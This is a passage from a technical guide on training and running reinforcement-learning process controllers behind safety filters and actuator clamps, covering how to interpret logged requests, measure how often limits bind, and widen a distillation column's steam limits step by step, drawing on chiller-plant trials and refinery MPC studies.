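Suppose that training starts in safe states, that rewards are bounded, and that the plant, the rewards and the filter don't change over time. The theorem then has three parts:

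- The system stays safe throughout training.
- An algorithm that converges on problems of this general kind still converges with the filter in place.
- If a policy is within ε of the best result achievable behind the filter, then running it behind the same filter gives a result within ε of the best safe policy.

The best safe policy never outputs an action that the filter would change, so it performs equally well with the filter in place. No filtered policy can do better, because the filter lets only safe actions reach the plant.

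The same argument applies to a plant clamp, even though it isn't a perfect filter, if "safe" is replaced by "within the clamp". The clipping formula leaves every permitted request unchanged and turns every other request into a permitted one. Training behind a fixed clamp therefore loses nothing in the long run relative to the best controller that obeys the clamp, provided the policy's inputs include the last applied value. No training method can recover the cost of the clamp itself, which is €45 an hour in the steam-saving example with a lower limit of 19.0 t/h.

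The theorem requires the filter to stay the same, so the best policy under a ceiling of 21.0 t/h has no guarantee if the ceiling is raised to 24.0 t/h. The safety part of the theorem also requires that safe states exist. If a feed fault can be large enough to cause a trip whatever the steam does, no state is safe forever, so engineers have to assume a largest disturbance. The theorem describes only the long run, and it doesn't establish how much training is needed or that a particular neural network will converge.

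The practical tests used approximate filters. Over five runs on each of two simulated driving tasks, policies trained behind filters matched or beat those trained without them. A filter that checked by simulation that the car could still reach a safe stop allowed no violations, while one that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their learned filter only approximates a perfect one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the safety or performance of the finished controller. On a simulated humanoid, their filter kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered reward with a safety rate of 99.95 per cent.

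*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to contests between two robots that both use only safe actions. In simulated games between an attacking and a defending robot, the paper's policy, which trained and ran with a learned filter in place, won 77.5 per cent of the time. The best policy trained without the filter won 68.1 per cent, but adding the filter afterwards cut this to 46.0 per cent. In a symmetrical version of the game, adding the filter late changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. The policies also differed in how their training handled safety, so the filter doesn't explain the whole gap.

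### When the limits change

Retraining the policy for each new set of limits is the most direct approach. The heating-network paper warns that changes to a plant may require updating the simulator and retraining the policy, generally with a new search for training settings. New limits may require such a search too. For DD-SRad on Ant, the best weight for the penalty on u² was 0.01 under tight limits and 0.001 under wide ones, although 0.005 worked well for both.

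Entering a larger Δ in the DD-SRad formula without retraining the policy scales up every move, including the small ones near the target. Suppose the tray responds at once, and a policy trained with Δ at 0.1 t/h halves small temperature errors every minute. With Δ at 0.5 t/h, the same outputs produce moves five times as large, so each correction overshoots, and the error changes sign and grows by half every minute. By contrast, raising an ordinary clamp from 0.1 to 0.5 t/h leaves moves below 0.1 t/h unchanged.

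Another approach is to randomise the limits during training. For each practice run, the simulator might draw an upper steam limit between 20.5 and 24.0 t/h and a move limit between 0.05 and 0.5. A single policy then trains under all of them, but if it can't tell the current limits from its inputs, it has to compromise. Suppose again that a known feed change will require 1.0 t/h more steam. Requesting 21.0 t/h five minutes early works well with a move limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, the same request brings the steam three minutes too soon, and the tray is 4 °C too hot until the feed changes.

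Adding L, H and Δ to the policy's inputs removes the need to compromise. The limits become part of the state, so the clipping formula is a fixed rule again, but training then has to cover the ways the limits can change. When an operator caps the steam at 20.5 t/h, for example, the policy could adjust the reflux to suit. The limit values should come from the system that enforces them.

There is less evidence for these two approaches than for retraining. Kasaura, Merton and Liao and their colleagues trained a separate policy for each set of limits, so their experiments don't test either approach. The closest support comes from training for actuator failures. The walking-robot study varied how much output a joint could deliver, which is much like randomising a range limit, and the aircraft study varied the positions of stuck control surfaces, but neither varied a move limit.

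If engineers plan to widen the limits in two or three stages, retraining the policy at each stage is probably simpler, because they can test each new policy before installing it. Retraining is too slow when operators can change a limit several times a shift. In that case, the policy needs the limits as inputs and training on many different limit values.

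## What a period under tight limits shows, and when to widen them

Engineers who run a policy under tight limits for a few months hope to learn whether they can safely loosen them. How much they learn depends mainly on whether the limits were binding. When no clamp binds, the plant data reflect the policy's own decisions. While a clamp binds, the column gets the same steam however far the policy's request exceeds the limit, so a good policy and a dangerous one can produce identical plant data. The two controllers with different move suppression produced identical data once the tray error reached 0.8 °C.

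### Reading the logged requests

Recording the requested values as well as the applied ones helps. But each request depends on the tray temperature, which the clamp has affected, so engineers can't use the log to tell exactly what moves the policy would make without the clamp.

Suppose two columns each have a controller that tries to remove the whole tray error in one move, using a model gain of 4 °C per t/h. Both have a move limit of 0.1 t/h, and both trays respond immediately. The model gain is correct for one column, but the other has a true gain of 10 °C per t/h, the unstable case from commissioning. A positive error in the table means the tray is too cold.

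| Minute | Error, right model | Request, right model | Error, wrong model | Request, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 °C | +0.50 t/h | 0.5 °C | +0.125 t/h |
| 1 | 1.6 °C | +0.40 t/h | −0.5 °C | −0.125 t/h |
| 2 | 1.2 °C | +0.30 t/h | 0.5 °C | +0.125 t/h |
| 3 | 0.8 °C | +0.20 t/h | −0.5 °C | −0.125 t/h |
| 4 | 0.4 °C | +0.10 t/h | 0.5 °C | +0.125 t/h |

The controller with the right model makes requests that exceed the limit by up to 0.40 t/h, compared with 0.025 t/h for the controller with the wrong model, so it looks worse by this measure. Without the limit, however, it would add 0.5 t/h once and make no further changes. The controller with the wrong model would increase its error from 0.5 °C to more than 25 °C within ten minutes if nothing else stopped it.

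Adding up the requests is misleading too. The controller with the right model requests 1.5 t/h in total, three times what it would add without the clamp, because the clamp keeps the tray cold and the controller keeps requesting increases. The direction of the requests is the useful warning in this log, since it reverses every minute on the column with the wrong model.

To predict behaviour under wider limits, engineers have to run the policy together with a model of the column. They can still use the log to check that model. If a simulation with the clamp on reproduces the logged requests, the same simulation with the clamp loosened is more credible.

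### A record without any binding

If no limit binds for a month, wider limits would have produced the same record. Each time the policy reads a temperature and requests a steam flow, the clamp passes the request unchanged. A wider clamp would have passed it too, so the next temperature would have been the same, and so on through the month.

This reasoning holds only if the policy stays the same and doesn't take the limits into account. A policy that receives the limits as inputs may change its requests as soon as the limits change. An MPC controller plans future moves within its limits, so wider limits can alter even a first move that was well inside the old limits.

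*Reinforcement Learning for Micro-Level Claims Reserving* (2026) reports a check of this sort on a policy that adjusts an insurer's estimates of what open claims will cost. In testing, the bounds rarely clipped the trained policy's adjustments, and the paper concludes that they did not materially distort what it had learned. The test supports only the narrower conclusion that looser bounds would hardly change the finished policy's adjustments on similar claims. The policy was also trained within those bounds, and one trained with looser bounds might behave differently.

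The more disturbances a column goes through without a limit binding, the more confident engineers can be that binding is rare. Suppose no limit binds in 60 independent disturbances. If the chance of binding in each were p, the probability of such a run would be (1 − p)⁶⁰, which falls to 0.05 when p is 0.049. Engineers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of binding is below about 5 per cent. For n disturbances without a binding, the upper bound is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 disturbances. A single binding among the 60 raises the bound to about 8 per cent.

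Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. On the column, hourly averages could hide a clamp that was active for three minutes. An hour of cold feed also counts as only one disturbance, even though it yields 60 one-minute readings.

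The bound covers only disturbances like those in the record. A policy that never hit its limits in spring may hit them in the first hot week of summer. The statistical test in *DEPLOY-RL* has the same weakness. In simulation, its false clearance rate rose from 4.4 per cent to 7.2 per cent when operating conditions shifted by 10 per cent from those assumed, and to 19.4 per cent when they shifted by 30 per cent. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2 per cent.

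### Measuring how much the limits bind

Two limits can clip the same request, so engineers need a rule for deciding which one was binding. If the steam is at 21.0 t/h and the policy requests 21.4, the request breaks both the range limit and the move limit. Only the range limit matters, because without the move limit the column would still get 21.0. The simplest test is to recalculate the applied value with one limit removed and see whether it changes. (When both limits happen to give the same value, both should count.)

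The table shows four measures for a day when the policy requested an average of 21.6 t/h of steam for half an hour while the clamp held it at 21.0 t/h.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time | Minutes in which the limit binds, divided by minutes in control | 30 of 1,440, or 2.1% |
| Gap | Request minus applied value, keeping the sign | +0.6 t/h on average |
| Duration | Length of each unbroken spell | 30 minutes |
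| Recovery | Time from the tray crossing its target to the request dropping below the limit | 4 minutes |

The length of each binding matters as well as the total share of time. Thirty separate one-minute bindings would also come to 2.1 per cent, but they would suggest noise or an over-aggressive controller, whereas one long spell suggests that the column needed more steam.

Engineers should record separately how often each limit acts, because a combined figure can hide differences between limits. *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which simulates a disaster and the public's reaction, reports separate figures. Each control action was at its lower limit in 5.9 per cent of steps, or one step of the 17 in the run, and never at its upper limit. The paper infers that clipping made a negligible difference. A different limit, which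 kept the simulated level of fear between 0 and 1, acted in 58.8 per cent of steps.

The point in the software where the request is logged also matters. Many policies pass their output through the tanh function, and *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) points out that tanh gives nearly identical results for 3, 4 and 5. If the column's request is 20 + 4 tanh(u), a raw output u of 3 gives 23.98 t/h and a raw output of 5 gives 24.00, but the raw output of 5 has to fall much further before the steam drops noticeably. Logging u as well as the request shows this difference and takes almost no extra effort.

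### Why a limit binds

A limit can bind for reasons that call for opposite responses. The signs in this table follow from how the column works. They are starting points for an investigation, because two causes can act at once.

| Cause | Typical signs in the log | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable operation at the limit | Long spells at one end while the product meets its specification | Consider widening |
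| Too little authority | Binding during upsets, with the tray off target | Consider widening |
| Excessive gain | Short spells at both ends, with requests that keep reversing | Retune or retrain |
| Faulty sensor | A long spell that other instruments don't explain | Repair the sensor |
| Habitual extremes | Requests near 16.0 or 24.0 t/h even for small errors | Retrain, or test thoroughly in simulation |

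The size of the gap between the requested and permitted flow helps show whether the limits are too tight. If the tray is 2 °C too cold at the upper limit of 21.0 t/h, and each additional t/h warms it by 4 °C, the column needs another 0.5 t/h. A request for 21.5 t/h then suggests that the range is too narrow. A steady request for 24.0 t/h, if applied, would eventually warm the tray by 12 °C when it needs only 2 °C, so windup, excessive gain or a tendency to request extreme values is a more likely explanation.

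This test can miss a faulty thermometer. If the thermometer reads 2 °C too low, a sensible policy will request 21.5 t/h, and the gap will exactly match the apparent error. Widening the range would then let the policy overheat the tray. Engineers should compare the reading with a neighbouring tray before interpreting the gap.

### How often trained policies go to extremes

Learned controllers for simulated robots often send commands near their limits. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) counted how often trained policies sent joint commands beyond 95 per cent of the permitted range. If commands were spread evenly over the range, 5 per cent would fall there. Across nine tasks and two training methods, the share ranged from 0.7 to 92.3 per cent, with a median of about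 24.

The table shows four of the tasks. One method gives the policy the location of its goal, and the other gives it a direction towards the goal, calculated from a learned map of the task. "Reached" is the share of test runs in which the robot got to the goal.

| Task | Extreme commands, location | Reached, location | Extreme commands, direction | Reached, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a maze | 92.3% | 0% | 0.7% | 6% |
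| Arm pushing an object to a far goal | 84.0% | 8% | 28.6% | 53% |
| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 35.5% | 20% | 60.7% | 16% |
| Four-legged robot, U-shaped maze | 16.9% | 45% | 12.9% | 59% |

The two policies with the most extreme commands did badly, but a correlation across four tasks is weak evidence that the extreme commands were the cause. There is clearer evidence that the training method can greatly affect how often commands are extreme. On the same humanoid and the same maze, one method produced almost no extreme commands, while nearly all of the other method's commands were extreme.

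Extreme commands are correct for some tasks. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained policies to bring a simulated cart to a target as fast as possible. The best solution is full thrust one way, then the other. Policies trained with SAC used at least 90 per cent of full thrust in 32 per cent of steps and took an average of 31.6 steps, close to the best possible 30.3.

Shamass then changed the training to push the policies towards the limits. The share of near-full thrust rose to 99 per cent, but the policies failed to switch direction at the right time and reached the target in only 2 per cent of tests. A milder version of the change cut the share to 5 per cent, and those policies reached the target in 58 per cent of tests. Ordinary SAC reached it in every test. The share alone therefore doesn't identify a good policy. On the column, where small errors need only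 small moves, frequent moves near the limits would be much harder to justify.

*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* explains that a network pushed to the extremes of its output is dangerous near the target because it tends to respond aggressively to small errors. The paper also describes a simulated flight in which the controller's commands switched back and forth for ten seconds although its output function was not saturated. Engineers therefore need to look for oscillation even when the controller spends little time at the limits.

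### The chiller trials

The trials that DeepMind, Google and Trane ran on two chiller plants are a rare documented case of people loosening a learned controller's limits on real equipment. One plant cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At one site the controller had 12 actions, including the temperature setpoints of three chillers, the flow of the condenser water pumps and the number of cooling towers in use.

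Before the trials, Luo and colleagues worked with Trane and the facility managers to write down the 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. The list was too strict, and when it left no permitted action, the team had to find which constraints conflicted and correct them with Trane.

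Other overly strict constraints were harder to notice. The learned controller searched only among permitted actions, so a log of its choices would show no gap between request and limit. The team found these constraints by comparing the controller's decisions with those of the conventional rules, which had sometimes taken actions that the controller would also have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. The team then worked with Trane to relax the constraints.

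This comparison is better evidence for widening than a gap in a log, because the equipment had already run that way. But it can't justify going beyond what the old rules did, and an action the rules took without harm may still cause harm under other conditions.

One of the controller's discoveries shows that a sensible-looking clamp can be wrong. The supply water could be no warmer than 45 °F at a master sensor. The sensor inside one chiller read 2 °F higher than the master sensor, so a chiller setpoint of 47 °F delivered water at 45 °F. The controller learned to use that setpoint. Clamping the setpoint at 45 °F would have held the water at 43 °F and wasted energy.

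The conventional rules ran each plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or produced no action. Either the development team or Trane could also switch it off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch by hand to resume. The heating network's PLC returned control to its policy automatically. Restarting by hand is slower, but it means somebody has to look at what went wrong.

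To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between the two controllers for three months at each site. They discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Trane's rules were a fair baseline because the team had tuned them beforehand.

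These figures don't show how much loosening the constraints contributed to the savings. Savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues tentatively attribute this to more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room to optimise, but they say the trials were too short to assess any one change. Savings were smallest on hot days with a high load, when the equipment was already near full capacity and looser software limits could hardly have helped.

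The trials also showed that cautious operation limits what anyone can learn from the data. The conventional rules had produced about ten times as much data as the learned controller, but many settings in those data never changed. Networks trained on them predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the actions. The team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller. A column with its steam held at 19.0 t/h for three months will have the same problem, because its data will contain almost no information about the effect of changing the steam.

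Google's earlier data-centre controller improved without wider limits. Gamble and Gao reported that its energy savings rose from 12 to about 30 per cent over nine months, while the company still kept it to a narrow operating range. They credit the growing supply of data. If a plant's operators retrained the policy and widened its limits in the same month, they could not tell which change had helped.

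### Choosing which limit to widen

Most limits are not worth widening. In *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, Xu, Huang and Tamayo analysed 26.5 hours of routine data from a predictive controller on a hydrotreater, a refinery unit that removes sulphur and nitrogen from oil. Relaxing the limits on 11 of its 41 controlled variables and 4 of its 15 manipulated variables would have raised profit. The limits on the other 30 controlled and 11 manipulated variables made no difference.

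Their calculation keeps each controlled variable's average at least two standard deviations from a limit, so reducing the variation can let the average move closer to the limit without widening the limit itself. The plant could capture 80 per cent of the ideal benefit by either relaxing the limits on 15 variables or reducing the variation of 14.

*Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built for the main column of a catalytic cracker at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava. The tool ranks the active limits by shadow price and compares each with its design value. In one hour of data, 8 of 58 limits were active. The tool set one aside because the process had already passed it, and recommended leaving four at their design values. Operators had tightened the other three, and the tool recommended restoring their design values.

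The three limits most valuable to relax were all at their design values, so a ranking by price alone would have started with limits that were probably set for good reasons. Two of the three tightened limits have the same price, 9,999, which looks more like a penalty weight in the calculation than a market value. The order of the list may therefore partly reflect how somebody set the weights.

A neural policy doesn't supply shadow prices. Engineers can calculate them from a separate steady-state model of the plant, if they have one they trust.

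### A procedure for widening

No published experiment seems to have tested a complete widening schedule for a learned process controller. The procedure below is based on the chiller trials, robot experiments and judgement. It applies once the engineers have confirmed why the limit binds and rechecked the alarm and trip calculations. On the column, they want to lower the bottom of the steam range from 19.0 t/h towards 17.5 t/h, where the product specification becomes the limit.

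1. Write down the expected result before changing anything. Lowering the limit to 18.5 t/h should cool the tray by 2 °C and save another €15 an hour. This step is judgement, but without it almost any result can look acceptable afterwards.

2. Run the policy in simulation under the new limit, through every disturbance it has passed before as well as any new ones. This also catches a policy that relies on the old limit. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026) uses this rule when adding skills to a controller: each version faces the whole fixed set of disturbances, and a failed update leaves the previous version in place.

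3. Change one limit and nothing else. The developers of a dancing humanoid robot in *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) changed one thing per version, tested it in simulation and then tried it on the robot with a crane for protection. They could link each change to a visible improvement or failure. They could not measure its size, because the floor, the operator and the session also varied.

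4. Alternate the old and new limits by day for the first few weeks, and compare days with similar feed. This deals with the problem the robot developers had, and the chiller trials show that it is practical on a working plant. The column needs time to settle after each change, so the engineers should discard the first hours of each day.

5. Stay at the new limit until the column has come through enough separate upsets. Sixty without trouble bound the rate of trouble at about 5 per cent. The statistics are sound for the present limit, but they don't carry over to the next one, which is a reason to keep the steps small.

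6. Go back to the previous limit if any of the agreed criteria are met, and let a person decide when to try again.

Work on robots gives the last step some support. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes a system that retrained its policy during use and kept the new version only if it passed verification trials. On one task the new version passed, and success in later tests rose from 35 to 70 per cent. On another the new version failed, so the system went back to the old one, and success was 40 per cent, the same as for a policy that had never changed. These two results illustrate the rule, but they are only weak evidence for it.

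These criteria might suit the column. The numbers are judgement, and another plant would need its own.

| What the engineers watch | Go back to 19.0 t/h if |
|---|---|
| Tray temperature | It falls by more than 3 °C instead of the expected 2 °C |
| Direction of requests | It reverses more than ten times in half an hour |
| Time at the move limit | It doubles compared with the previous stage |
| Product and equipment | The product fails its specification or the controller causes an alarm |
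| Operators | They take the steam away from the policy more than once for the same reason |

A fall of 3 °C would mean that each t/h changes the temperature by 6 °C rather than 4 °C, so the engineers would have to redo every calculation that used the smaller figure. The operators' criterion is there because they may know about a problem like the weak bottom pump before any instrument shows it.

If the range clamp acts last, engineers going back to the old lower limit should raise it from 18.5 to 19.0 t/h at 0.1 t/h a minute, because raising it in one step would override the move limit. If they installed a retrained policy for the new stage, they should restore the old policy together with the old limit.

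Waiting for evidence before widening the limits costs money. With one upset a day, no alternating, and stages at 19.0, 18.5 and 18.0 t/h, waiting for 60 upsets at each stage takes 180 days and forgoes about €130,000 in steam savings. Waiting for 300 at each stage, to bound the rate at 1 per cent, would take 900 days and forgo about €650,000. If the worst likely result is a few hours of poor product, the engineers could reasonably widen the limits in less than 180 days. If a mistake could set off a trip, more simulation tests are probably a better use of time than another year at 19.0 t/h.
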